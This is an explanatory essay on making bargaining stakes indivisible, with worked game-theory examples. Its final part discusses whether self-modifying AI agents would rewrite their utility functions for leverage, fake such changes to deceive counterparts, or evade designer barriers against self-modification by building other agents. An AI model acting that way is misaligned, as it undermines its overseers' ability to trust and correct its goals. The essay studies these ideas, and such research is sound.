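# Making a stake indivisible on purpose: bargaining leverage and agents that can rewrite their own preferences

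## What it means to make a stake indivisible on purpose

Making a stake indivisible on purpose is a bargaining tactic. A party that could have settled for part of what is in dispute makes itself unable to do so, and lets the other side see this. The other side can then only concede the whole or go without a deal.

In the classic example, from Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), a buyer wants to convince a seller that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying so is not much use, because the seller may well know what the house is worth to the buyer. Schelling suggests that the buyer make the claim true by signing an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The buyer then shows the seller the contract.

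At a price of $16,000, the buyer comes out $4,000 ahead. At $16,001 he also owes the $5,000 forfeit, so he would pay $21,001 in all for something worth $20,000 to him, and he would rather walk away. If the forfeit were only $3,000, he would still pay up to $17,000, and a seller who worked this out would hold out for that price.

The buyer's incentives really have changed, so he isn't bluffing. A bluffer claims that he will not pay more, then pays more if the seller calls him on it. Here the seller would gain nothing even by reading the buyer's mind. The buyer has made every deal except his favorite worse for himself, but if they fail to agree, he still has no house and owes nobody anything, just as before.

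### The basic terms and a $100 example

The stake is the thing in dispute, which the parties could in principle divide. In Schelling's story, it is part of the price rather than the house, which nobody proposes to divide. Suppose the seller would accept any price from $16,000 up. The stake is then the $4,000 between that minimum and the most the buyer would pay, and the bet is a way for the buyer to claim all of it.

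The disagreement outcome is what each party gets without a deal, and the bargaining range is the set of deals that both prefer to that outcome. Schelling argued that logic alone can't determine which deal in this range the parties will reach, because at any point in it, at least one party would concede more rather than lose the deal, and the other knows this.

A few years earlier, the mathematician John Nash had offered a way to pick a point in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He describes each person by a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. He sets the number for no deal at zero, so the numbers measure gains. He then sets conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. It should not pass over a deal that is better for both people. If the situation is symmetric, the two should gain equally. Removing deals they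 would not have chosen anyway should not change the settlement. Nash proves that the only rule that satisfies these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution.

For example, two parties, A and B, have $100 to divide. If they agree on a split, they keep the money, and if they don't, both get nothing. Each values money in proportion to its amount. If A receives *x* dollars, the product of the gains is *x* × (100 − *x*). The product is 1,600 for an 80-20 split and 2,400 for 60-40, and it reaches its maximum of 2,500 at 50-50, which is therefore the default split.

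It is a default because Nash assumed two highly rational people, equally skilled at bargaining, each with full knowledge of what the other wants. Unlike Schelling's buyer, they can't do anything to themselves before the talks that would change what they will accept.

The disagreement outcome need not be zero. The political scientist James Fearon uses the same $100 in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain why states usually have something to gain from negotiating. Each side can pay $20 to fight and has an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so neither will accept less, and the bargaining range shrinks to splits that give each side between $30 and $70. The midpoint is still $50. But if A alone had a fallback worth $30 and B had none, Nash's rule would give A $65. A side can therefore get more by improving its fallback.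 Making the stake indivisible on purpose instead removes deals from the range and leaves the fallback unchanged.

### Physical, sincere and manufactured indivisibility

Some stakes are physically hard to divide. Schelling's example is a pair of neighbours who want a scout troop. Running it takes ten hours a week, each thinks it worth eight hours of his own time, and one man has to do the whole job. They could solve this with a side payment, which is compensation in something other than the stake itself. One man would run the troop, and the other would pay him or do his gardening. Schelling thinks it far from certain that they would reach such a deal.

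Fearon thinks that physical indivisibility rarely explains much between states. The obvious candidate is a throne, which seats one prince at a time. But states can pay each other or link one issue to another, and in principle they can also take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Where an issue stays indivisible in practice, Fearon looks for the cause in domestic politics and similar mechanisms, not in the nature of the thing. (A single $100 bill is indivisible too, but anyone can get change.)

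A party may also refuse to accept only part of a thing because of what the thing means to it. Psychologists speak of sacred values, which a community treats as having infinite worth, so that even the idea of trading them is offensive. A party's reaction to money is one sign of whether its refusal is sincere. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes interviews with Israelis and Palestinians in which Jeremy Ginges and his colleagues found that adding money to a proposed compromise over a sacred value made people less willing to accept it. Even sincere indivisibility may be less fixed than it looks. Sosis's *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* disputes the common view that people perceive sacred land as an indivisible whole, and argues that they think about it differently from a shrine or a cemetery, whose boundaries are clear.

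Indivisibility is manufactured when a party, like the buyer, could have accepted part of the stake but made itself unable to do so in order to get more.

Manufactured and sincere indivisibility look much the same to the other side. In both cases the party turns down half the stake and any side payment, and a party that wants leverage has every reason to copy the indignation of a sincere one. A binding that works also makes the refusal real: once the buyer has signed his bet, he is as unwilling to pay $16,500 as a man who never much liked the house. The cases differ in whether the party would once have taken a part and why it stopped, and the other side seldom has good evidence about that. Schelling concedes that, even in his own examples, an observer can seldom tell with confidence whether a party uses the tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident.

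Waiting to see who gives way under pressure doesn't help much either. In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni et al., 2009), 212 business students negotiated in pairs over logging on land that one side, in the story, held sacred. Beforehand, some students wrote as passionately as they could about the principles involved, while others wrote down how they would approach the meeting. When both sides had a good alternative to a deal, a court case they would probably win, 21% of the pairs who had written about principles failed to agree, against 4% of the rest. When the alternatives were poor, the figures were 0% and 8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

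The researchers call such values "pseudo-sacred" because people hold to them only as long as their circumstances allow. The numbers are small (roughly five failed pairs against one in the first comparison), and students playing assigned roles are weak evidence about deep conviction. Still, if the pattern holds, a party's eventual concession doesn't prove that its talk of principle was a tactic. Motives can also be mixed. Goddard (2009), writing on Jerusalem and Northern Ireland, argues that politicians chose their rhetoric for advantage and then became locked into it.

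### Ways of binding oneself

Binding is any step that makes a later concession impossible, damaging or unwanted for the party that takes it. The house buyer uses a penalty, but Schelling points out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The third party has reason to accept, because otherwise the seller will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Such a contract mostly moves the negotiation to someone else, who the buyer hopes will be harder to find or less willing to yield. The buyer could make the same bet with many people, so that buying them all out would be expensive.

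He could also send a delegate with fixed instructions. Suppose a board of directors has authorised its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The agent may privately think $17,000 is a fair price, but he has no power to offer it. Schelling sees the same structure in American diplomacy. An executive that is free to strike the best deal it can may concede point after point, but if Congress has bound it by law and will not meet in time to change that law, its negotiating partners can see that its position is firm.

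An aroused public can take the place of the board. Before a wage negotiation, union officials who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 tell their members that management can easily pay $2, and perhaps that any negotiator who brings back much less is incompetent. By the time talks open, the officials can't accept $1.60 even if they want to, because the members would reject it or throw them out. Management now faces a strike that the union's leaders have given up the power to prevent.

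Tying a demand to a principle gives it a natural stopping place. A union's vow never to go below $2.07½ an hour is hard to believe, since $2.02¼ would do nearly as well. A vow to uphold cost-of-living increases, which happen to come out at $2.07½, is easier to believe, because accepting less would mean giving up the principle, along with whatever the union won in past disputes by appealing to it. Identity can work the same way. If a people has declared a piece of land part of who it is, it cannot sell even one field of that land without taking back the declaration.

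The last route is to change what one wants. Schelling raises this option and quickly drops it. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could move his business, and the house would then really be worth only $16,000 to him. But he would then be paying $16,000 for a $16,000 house, and would lose the $4,000 gain he was after. Later, when discussing threats, Schelling notes that a strong enough desire for revenge would make a self-damaging threat believable, and adds that this option is probably most available to people who truly are vengeful.

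Moving the business fails because it lowers the value of winning along with the value of compromise. A threshold preference would lower only the value of compromise. A would value $80 or more exactly as before but regard every smaller share as worse than no deal. People cannot usually adopt such a preference at will, but a self-modifying agent, one that can change its own code or values, perhaps could. It would decide whether to do so based on the preferences it had before the change.

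### When the tactic is available

However a party commits itself, the other side has to see and understand the commitment. A buyer who signs the bet but doesn't tell the seller has given up his flexibility for nothing. When the commitment rests on reputation, both the opening demand and the final terms must become public, which is why a party with no public of its own may try to insist on secret talks. The commitment must also be hard to undo. Schelling cautions that outside invented cases like the house example, commitments are difficult to establish, and often neither side knows quite how strong they are.

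The other side may be able to do the same thing, though not always equally well. A democratic government and a totalitarian one may differ in how far public opinion can bind them. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final, so whoever speaks first wins. But if the parties bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. In the $100 example, two letters that each demand $60 leave both parties with nothing. This danger discourages people from binding themselves, but the advantage of being first encourages them to do it quickly. When the second incentive is stronger and everyone binds too early, the result is a commitment race.

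A party can also wreck the deal on its own by fixing its demand above what the other side will accept. In Fearon's version of the $100 example, a fight is worth $30 to each side. If A binds itself to accept nothing under $80, B can get at most $20 from a deal, so B does better to fight. A then ends up with a gamble worth $30 instead of the $50 it would have received from an even split.

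## How an all-or-nothing demand changes a bargain

A's demand for $80 backfired because B could do better by fighting. If neither side can fight and both get nothing when they fail to agree, the same demand works. The simplest case to calculate is one where only A binds itself, and B sees the binding, understands it and has made no commitment of its own. We still measure A's success by the preferences it had before the change, since A could give itself new preferences that almost any result would satisfy.

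### A threshold in the $100 example

Suppose A adopts a threshold preference at $80, so that it would rather have no deal than take $79. The remaining deals give A between $80 and $100. The product of the two gains is 1,600 at $80, 900 at $90 and zero at $100, so the Nash solution is at the threshold. A gets $80 instead of $50, and B gets $20.

Any threshold between $50 and $100 has this effect, but a threshold of $40 does not, because it removes only deals the parties would not have chosen anyway.

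A also gains if Nash's formula is replaced by the other well-known rule, which Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 and Rausser and Simon (2016) describe in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*. This rule gives both parties the same fraction of the most that each could get from a deal. Before the binding, each could get up to $100, so they split the money evenly. Afterwards, A could still get $100 but B could get at most $20, so A takes five times as much as B, or about $83.

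If A's threshold is $100, however, B gets nothing whether or not there is a deal. Nash's theory applies only when at least one deal would benefit both parties, so it makes no prediction here. B might sign anyway, or might refuse because A has annoyed it, since refusing would cost it nothing. Schelling sets this possibility aside in his house example, where the buyer wins unless the seller is so enraged that he withholds the house out of spite. Refusing out of spite would cost B $20 if the threshold were $80, and $1 if it were $99. A therefore has reason to demand less than the full $100, but how much less depends on B's temper, which isn't part of the formula.

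### When the alternative is a fight

Now the parties fight if they can't agree. A wins the whole $100 with probability 0.6, and each side pays $20 to fight. The fight is worth $40 to A (0.6 × 100 − 20) and $20 to B (0.4 × 100 − 20), so A won't take less than $40, and B won't leave A with more than $80. If A's share is *x*, A gains *x* − 40 compared with fighting, and B gains 80 − *x*. The product of the two gains is largest at *x* = 60.

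A threshold of $80 leaves only the deal at the upper end of the range. That deal gives B $20, the same as fighting, so B's acceptance is slightly uncertain, and a careful A would choose $79. The threshold still raises A's share from $60 to about $80.

If A insists on the whole, B must choose between nothing and a fight worth $20 to it, so B fights. A then gets $40 on average, $20 less than it would have had through ordinary bargaining. B also ends up $20 worse off.

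A's result therefore stays at $60 for any threshold up to $60, rises dollar for dollar with the threshold to $80, and drops to $40 for any higher threshold. The best threshold is just below those that start a fight. In this example, making the stake strictly indivisible hurts A, who does better by making it indivisible only below a level that B will still accept.

### What side payments do to the gain

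So far the stake has been money, so neither side could compensate the other with anything else. Suppose the stake is instead a strip of land worth $100 to each side, and any fraction of the land is worth the same fraction of $100. The odds and costs of fighting stay the same. A refuses any deal that gives it less than 80% of the land, but it values money as much as before.

B can now hand over 80% of the strip and ask for $20 back, because A's preference rules out small pieces of land but not payments to B. A then holds $60 in net value. Since both sides can adjust the payment freely, the Nash solution gives A the same $60 it would have had with no threshold.

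A can do worse than this if it makes the strip indivisible by raising the value it places on winning. Suppose A comes to see the strip as part of its identity, so that the whole strip is worth $300 to A and any smaller part is worth nothing, while A values money as before. A fight is now worth 0.6 × 300 − 20 = $160 to A, and still $20 to B. The obvious deal is that A takes the whole strip and pays B some amount *m*. A's gain over fighting is 300 − *m* − 160, or 140 − *m*, and B's gain is *m* − 20. The product of the two gains is largest when *m* is 80.

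A gets all the land and pays $80 for it. By its new preferences, the land is worth $300, so A is $220 ahead. By its original preferences, the land is worth $100, so A is only $20 ahead. By those same preferences, it would have been $60 ahead if it had never changed them, and even the fight would have been worth $40.

A's payment rises with *V*, the value it places on the whole. For any *V* of at least 100, A pays 20 + 0.2*V*, which leaves it with 80 − 0.2*V* as measured by its original preferences. By that measure, the deal at *V* = 200 is no better for A than the fight would have been before the change, and at *V* = 400 A gains nothing. B collects more as A's attachment to the land grows, so it would benefit from encouraging that attachment.

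Fearon points out that side payments can in principle divide almost any stake, so a party that wants to use indivisibility as leverage must bind itself to refuse compensation as well as division. In the land example, A must refuse both to pay B for the strip and to accept payment from B for taking less. People who hold sacred values sometimes refuse money in this way. A party that only raises its valuation of the stake becomes willing to pay more for it.

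Compensation can also fail for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. Schelling mentions payments that would be evidence of illegal collusion, payments that stockholders would misunderstand, and parties that don't trust each other enough. He adds that when each side can compensate the other mainly by conceding on another subject, each stake is indivisible unless the parties negotiate both subjects together.

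In his example, two parties face two jobs. Each job costs 3 to do, can't be shared, and is worth 2 to the reluctant party and 4 to the keener one. If they discuss the jobs separately, the keener party has to do both. The reluctant party would never do a job for a benefit of 2, and the keener party can't credibly threaten to leave a job undone when it values the job at more than the cost. If the keener party can link the jobs by offering to do one only if the reluctant party does the other, the reluctant party gets a benefit of 4 for a cost of 3, and agrees. The keener party's cost falls from 6 to 3. The reluctant party therefore gains by keeping the jobs separate, and can do so without changing what it wants.

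A narrow agenda may widen during the talks, though. Schelling notes that the committed side has a way out if the parties can bring in new subjects, or replace a wage increase with fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage figure. This helps the committed side if it has overreached, but if the other side can see the way out from the start, the commitment gives little leverage.

### Preferences that merely undervalue a part

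A could make a less abrupt change than a threshold by remaining willing to accept any share but coming to value partial shares disproportionately little. Let the stake be 1, A's share be *x*, and A's utility be *x*ᵃ, where A can choose the number *a*. B still values its share in proportion to its size, and both get zero without a deal.

Nash's rule then picks the *x* that maximises *x*ᵃ(1 − *x*). Setting the derivative to zero gives *a*(1 − *x*) = *x*, so A's share is *a*/(1 + *a*).

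| *a* | What half the stake is worth to A, if the whole is worth 1 | A's share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.90 |

With *a* = 4, A gets the same 80% as it did with a threshold, even though it would now accept any share, however small, over no deal. One explanation uses elasticity, the percentage by which a party's utility rises when its share rises by 1%. A's elasticity is *a* at every share, and B's is 1. The Nash solution divides the stake in the ratio of the two elasticities, here four to one. Rausser and Simon prove a more general result: a replacement bargainer wins better terms than the original exactly when its utility is more elastic at the point where the original would have settled. When A gives up 1% of its share, it loses about 4% of its total gain in utility from the deal, so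 it will run a larger risk of breakdown to avoid the concession.

Economists usually discuss this in terms of attitudes to risk. When *a* is below 1, each extra unit of the stake adds less utility than the one before (the function is concave), so A is risk-averse and prefers a sure half to a coin toss for the whole. When *a* is above 1, each extra unit adds more (the function is convex), and A prefers the coin toss. The best-known result, a 1981 theorem of Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that Rausser and Simon restate, is that making a bargainer more risk-averse leads to a better deal for its opponent. A party should therefore want to seem, or become, as fond of risk as it can.

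Several papers on misstated utilities examine what happens if bargainers act on that advice by lying. In these "distortion games", each party reports a utility function, Nash's rule is applied to the reports, either by an arbitrator or as a settled custom, and each party then values the outcome by its true utility. A's outcome is likewise valued by its original preferences, but A actually changes what it wants, so nobody can catch it in a lie.

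The early answers were reassuring. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies two people who divide a single good and may each claim any risk-averse utility function. Each does best to claim the least risk-averse function available, whatever the other claims. That function is a straight line, which values the good in proportion to its amount. Both people claim it, so they split the good equally. In the table, this means that neither can claim an *a* above 1, so both claim 1.

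Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, notes that this result holds only if the parties know each other's ranking of the possible outcomes, and so can lie only about their attitudes to risk. With several goods and unknown tastes, no claim is best against every opponent. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, shows that the outcome can still be moderate. If two people may report any increasing concave utilities over several goods, one stable result is the division they would reach by starting with equal incomes and trading at market prices.

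But all these results depend on the ban on convex claims, and a manufactured indivisible stake requires exactly such a claim. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, objects that a person willing to misstate his utility has no reason to tell only lies that make him look risk-averse, at least where no arbitrator restricts him. Without the ban, many outcomes are possible instead of only the equal split, and who moves first starts to matter.

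The link between risk aversion and weak bargaining is also looser than the standard theorem suggests. Rausser and Simon show that for any bargainer, there can be another who is more averse to every gamble except those that might end in breakdown or a deal almost as bad, and who still gets better terms against every opponent. This helps A, which needs to be unusually unafraid of losing the deal, compared with how much it minds conceding, but doesn't need a general taste for gambling.

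### How a coin toss can undo it

In the table, the parties can choose only a definite split. Nash's theory also allows them to agree on a lottery, which removes all of A's gain.

With *a* = 4 again, the 80-20 split is worth 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, to A and 0.2 to B. A fair coin toss for the whole is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer to toss. For any *a* above 1, every definite split that leaves something to both gives them utilities that add up to less than 1, while the utilities from any lottery over the whole add up to exactly 1. Nash's rule then selects the lottery that gives them equal utility, the fair coin toss, which returns A's expected share to 0.5.

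With convex preferences, A would turn down a sure 84% of the stake for the coin toss. But it has swapped a sure half for an even chance of all or nothing. Judged by its original preferences, A gains nothing from that swap if it was risk-neutral and is worse off if it was even slightly risk-averse.

In Gómez's distortion game, the parties toss a coin for everything if, under their reported preferences, lotteries could improve on some of the definite splits. He finds that a party that can credibly commit to a report before the other moves can choose any outcome that gives each side at least as much true utility as the coin toss would.

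Under Nash's rule, each party gets at least half of the utility it reports for the whole. So A would commit itself to a utility function under which its target share is worth exactly half as much as the whole. B could then either agree to a split that gives A at least the target or trigger the coin toss.

In the $100 example, the coin flip is worth $50 to B if B is risk-neutral, so A can't get more than $50 and gains nothing by moving first. If B's utility is instead the square root of its share, a sure $25 is as good to B as an even chance of $100, and A can hold out for $75. A's gain from moving first equals the amount B would give up to avoid gambling. Gómez's example follows the same pattern with two goods. Depending on the reports, the more risk-averse person can end up with anything from a quarter to a half of each good.

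A threshold preference works better against lotteries, though how well depends on how much A minds a small share. In the $100 example without a fight, suppose A treats any share under $80 as *L* dollars worse than no deal. The size of *L* didn't matter before, but it does with lotteries, because B can propose a draw in which A gets $80 if it wins and nothing if it loses.

If *L* is close to zero, A hardly minds losing the draw, and the Nash solution has A win it with probability 5/8. A then gets $50 on average, so the threshold gains A nothing. If *L* is 80, A wins with probability 7/8 and averages $70. The draw disappears only when *L* reaches 240, which leaves A with a certain $80. Below that level, B's gain from a small chance of getting everything outweighs A's loss from granting it under Nash's rule.

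This fits a pattern that Roth and Rothblum (1982) identified in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*. Risk aversion is a handicap when the parties bargain over sure things. But when an agreement could leave a party worse off than no deal, a more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will agree. A threshold with a large *L* puts A in that position, because A now considers losing the draw far worse than walking away. If A's utility is *x*⁴ instead, it considers no outcome worse than no deal, so B can get A to agree by offering a gamble.

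Whether risk aversion helps or hurts a bargainer is even less certain outside Nash's framework. Osborne models bargaining as a war of attrition in which each side is unsure about the other, and finds that a bargainer may want to appear more risk-averse than he is.

In the fight example, A's worst mistake was to insist on the whole when B would fight. If they instead drew lots at the same odds as the fight, A would get $60 on average and B would get $40, compared with $40 and $20 from fighting, because neither would pay the $20 cost of the fight. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) makes the general argument that a war over something indivisible is itself an expensive lottery, so both sides would do better with a free lottery at the same odds, even if they like risk.

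Powell concludes that indivisibility doesn't explain war by itself. He thinks the real obstacle is that states can't commit to honouring the result. He compares it with a contract dispute, where both sides prefer arbitration to an expensive trial, but only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. The figures here support his view. Whoever loses the draw gets nothing by accepting the result, but a fight is still worth $40 to A and $20 to B. The loser will therefore fight unless someone can hold it to the result.

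So with an enforceable lottery, insisting on the whole leaves A at $60, the same as without any binding. A gains from a binding mainly when nobody can enforce a draw, or when A has come to dread losing one. The first case is hard for A to arrange, because A must be able to commit to its refusal in a setting where the two sides can't commit to the result of a coin toss.

### When one-sided binding pays

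These results depend on whether A does better with a gamble or a safe settlement. Let *n* be the value to A, under its original preferences, of what it would get by bargaining normally, *d* the value of no deal, *t* the value of getting its threshold, and *p* the probability that B gives in. A does better by binding itself if *pt* + (1 − *p*)*d* is greater than *n*, that is, if *p* is greater than (*n* − *d*)/(*t* − *d*).

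In the $100 example without a fight, a threshold of $80 is worthwhile for A if B gives in more than 62.5% of the time. With the fight, a little over 50% is enough, because A still gets $40 if B refuses. A must also subtract any cost of setting up the binding.

For *p* to be high, B must believe the binding is real and must prefer conceding to taking its fallback. For *t* to be worth what it seems, there must be no way to charge A for its win or to settle the matter with an enforceable random draw. The change must also leave the prize as valuable as it was, as the house buyer's bet did.

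Schelling describes a more elaborate way to meet this last condition in a footnote about two firms that can profit only by dealing with each other. One firm sells an outsider royalties on its output, set so high that the two firms together would just break even at their best level of output and lose money at any other. The firm that sold the royalties can now afford only a deal that gives it the entire original profit, which it passes on to the outsider. It gains the lump sum the outsider paid at the start, which is a little less than the whole profit. Like the bet on the house, the scheme fails if the other firm can reach the outsider and negotiate a release.

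B's limit is the hardest thing for A to know. Suppose that in the fight example, A's best guess at the largest share B would concede is $80, but the true figure is equally likely to be anything from $70 to $90. If A sets its threshold at $80, B gives in half the time and fights half the time. A then averages $60, the same as it would get from ordinary bargaining if that still ended, on average, at the midpoint. A does best with a threshold of $70, which B always accepts. If B's limit is equally likely to be anything from $60 to $100, the best threshold is still $70, but B refuses it and fights a quarter of the time. A then averages $62.50, which is $2.50 more than it would get from ordinary bargaining.

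## Would an agent that can rewrite its preferences do this?

In the $100 example, a threshold preference at $80 could raise A's share from $50 to $80. But A has to decide whether to adopt it using its current preferences, under which $50 is much better than nothing. It seems odd that an agent that wants money would change itself so that it turns down $50.

### Why an agent would normally keep its goals

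The usual view is that it wouldn't. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and to write down their goals as explicit utility functions. They will then want to protect those functions, because an agent can judge a new goal only by its current one, and by that standard the change will nearly always look worse. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk on the paper, gives the example of an arsonist who changes a book-loving agent's goal to burning books. The agent has good reason to guard against this change, since it would spend its future destroying what it now values.

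*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It proves that a suitably designed agent doesn't need a penalty for self-modification in its utility function to keep it from making dangerous changes to itself. The proof assumes that nothing the agent later perceives depends on whether it has modified itself, which is reasonable if nobody outside can see or touch its internals. But suppose B can inspect A's code, and offers A $80 if it has a threshold and $50 if it doesn't. Then what A perceives does depend on the modification, so the theorem doesn't cover this case.

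Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because an agent has to store its utility function physically. In the first, the agent has a strange goal that refers to the stored function, such as keeping its value at zero for as long as possible. In the second, the function takes up so much memory that the agent deletes the parts it doesn't expect to use. He thinks neither of these is likely to matter much.

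Omohundro finds the third exception more interesting, and credits it to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict could give itself a taste for retribution, even when retribution is costly, and then reveal it to potential attackers. If they believe the agent, they will be deterred, and the agent will be better off by its old preferences. Omohundro adds that the need to be believed complicates matters. A taste for revenge protects what an agent already has, while a threshold preference is a way to get more, but both help the agent only because someone else sees the change and reacts to it.

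### The conditions for a change that pays

The economist James Miller, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote a paper on this exception. According to the abstract, an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might modify its utility function to become better at bargaining, making promises and threats, and carrying out or resisting blackmail (quoted in Häggström 2020, *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*).

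The three authors think that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better by the old one. This will usually require that the agent cares how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe its utility function.

The first condition can hold when someone else responds to A's preferences themselves and not only to its behaviour. Otherwise, A could get the same money by changing its behaviour and keeping its preferences. Miller and his co-authors give the example of a villain who holds a gun to an agent's head and has a scanner that reads utility functions. He will kill the agent and destroy everything it values unless it changes what it wants, so a change in behaviour alone won't satisfy him. B is a much milder version of the villain. It offers more to an agent that it knows would refuse a smaller offer.

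Their negotiation example is the $100 case without a fight. If one agent would suffer enormous disutility from getting less than, say, 80% of the money, the other will probably agree to give it at least $80. If both have made the same change, both get nothing. They don't derive this from a theory of bargaining. They also warn that the variety of possible negotiations is vast, and that they don't know which kinds an AI would expect to face or what it would learn about negotiating, so they are very unsure how it would change its utility function to gain an advantage.

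They argue more broadly against the "strong orthogonality thesis", which holds that in any environment, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They object that a smarter agent understands game theory better, and may end up with different goals as a result. They also state that nothing in their analysis weakens the case that such systems are dangerous, and indeed an agent that changes its goals to get its way with others hasn't necessarily become nicer.

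### What the change has to be worth

If neither side gets anything without a deal, a threshold at $80 is better for A than an even split when *p*, the probability that B gives in, is above 0.625. This assumes that changing its preferences costs A nothing. If A's new values later lead to choices that cost it $10 by its original preferences, whether or not B gives in, the threshold is worth 80*p* − 10, and *p* must be above 0.75. If the later cost is $30, A can't gain even if B is certain to give in.

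A cost like this could easily arise. Suppose A's new preference applies to every $100 it divides, and A later meets C, who has a fallback worth $40 and so will never leave A more than $60. Without the threshold, they would have split the $60 gain equally, and A would have received $30. The threshold prevents a deal, so A loses that $30, which is exactly what it won from B. A one-in-three chance of meeting someone like C is enough to produce the expected cost of $10.

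The amount A would get by bargaining normally also matters. In the table, the threshold is still $80 and A still gets nothing if B refuses.

| A's share from ordinary bargaining | *p* must exceed, if the change costs nothing later | *p* must exceed, if it later costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| $50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| $70 | 0.875 | 1.00 (it never pays) |

Rasmusen bases a model of bargaining on the intuition that whoever has the larger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less incentive to be tough. If that holds for self-modifying agents, those that expect a poor deal without a threshold would be the most tempted to adopt one.

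B may also doubt that A has changed. Suppose B gives in 90% of the time when it believes A has changed, and holds out for half when it doesn't. A then needs B to believe the change is real at least 69% of the time, or 83% with the $10 cost.

The change is more attractive if A can use it repeatedly. With *p* at 0.7, A gains an average of $6 from each bargain, so two bargains would more than cover a one-time cost of $10. But an agent that expects many more bargains should also expect to meet more people like C.

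### Changing values or committing to an action

A could try to get the same $80 by keeping its preferences and committing itself to refuse anything less, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet. The two methods start to differ when B holds out.

If A has only committed to refusing an even split, it still wants the $50 that split would give it. B knows that A would pay up to $50 to get out of the commitment. If a release costs $20, A can buy it, accept the even split and end up with $30, so B has good reason to wait. If A has instead changed its values, it would pay nothing for a release and might even pay to prevent one.

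The difference should grow with the agent's ability. Omohundro warns that an intelligent system will treat any barrier to improving itself as a problem to solve. If its designers make it feel revulsion at changing its own code, it may build other agents to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and change the new layer. A commitment is the same kind of barrier if the agent still wants to compromise. A preference could fail in the same way unless it is about who ends up with what. If A hates only the act of accepting less than $80 but still wants money, it can send someone else to accept $50.

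The main drawback of changing values is that the new values affect everything the agent does afterwards, as the meeting with C showed. A could write the preference narrowly, so that it covers only this stake and this opponent, but it's hard to define those limits in advance. Miller and his co-authors face this problem when they consider an agent that refuses to give in to blackmail. They think an opponent who won't settle for less than $80 is close to a blackmailer, but they ask how to tell him apart from one who reasonably asks for $50, or from a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. An agent that defined blackmail wrongly might refuse to buy coffee, or lose the ability to buy off some of its enemies when that would be useful.

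Value change can also do things that no commitment to an action can. In one of the paper's examples, an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it. It visibly changes itself so that it can't stand green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, which is what it originally wanted. This works only if the AI really minds, because a promise to act upset wouldn't give its enemies a reason to make paperclips.

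Some agents might need neither method. In repeated dealings, a reputation for walking away can make a demand believable without any change of values. But the ability to rewrite itself makes an agent's reputation less effective. Miller and his co-authors point out that such an agent can ruin its reputation and then modify itself to win back trust, so it has less to lose by misbehaving, and others will rely less on its record.

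According to some decision theories (theories of rational choice), an agent should carry out a costly refusal if being the sort of agent that refuses was the best policy to begin with. Such an agent could hold out for $80 without any new preferences, provided that B understood how it reasons. Miller and his co-authors say that the choice of decision theory probably matters to their scenarios, but they don't pursue the question.

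### Faking the change

The most obvious objection is that A would do better to pretend. Suppose a real change gets B to give in 90% of the time. The change is then worth $72 to A, or $62 with the later cost of $10. If A only pretends and B doesn't believe it, A can still accept the even split, so a pretence that works with probability *x* is worth 50 + 30*x* dollars. Pretending is therefore better than really changing if it works more than 73% of the time, or more than 40% if the real change has the $10 cost. Miller and his co-authors agree that an agent would rather convince others falsely than actually change.

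B can work this out too. It gets $20 if it gives in, while holding out for half gets it $50 from a faker and nothing from an agent that has really changed. So it should give in only if it is more than 60% sure that the change is real. If too many agents fake, B will hold out against all of them, and those that really changed will get nothing.

Economists have studied a related problem, in which a rational bargainer can imitate a stubborn one who never gives way. The standard models used stubborn types to narrow down what the rational bargainer would get. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2022) changes one assumption and lets the stubborn types choose their opening demands. In its model, when such types are rare, any feasible payoff for the rational bargainer is possible in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. An agent that rewrites itself also chooses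 its own demand. So even if genuine threshold preferences were rare, we couldn't work out from theory alone how much a pretender could get.

The reply to the objection is that agents with real thresholds would look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and his co-authors suggest that an agent could show others its code, or rewrite the code to make its goals easier to read. Agents that wanted to keep other details private could all submit to a program that inspects each one and reports only its utility function. Behaviour is also evidence, because an agent that pretends to have different values must sometimes act against its real ones to keep up the pretence. Miller and his co-authors expect many kinds of AI to want to make a change of values credible, whatever their final goals are.

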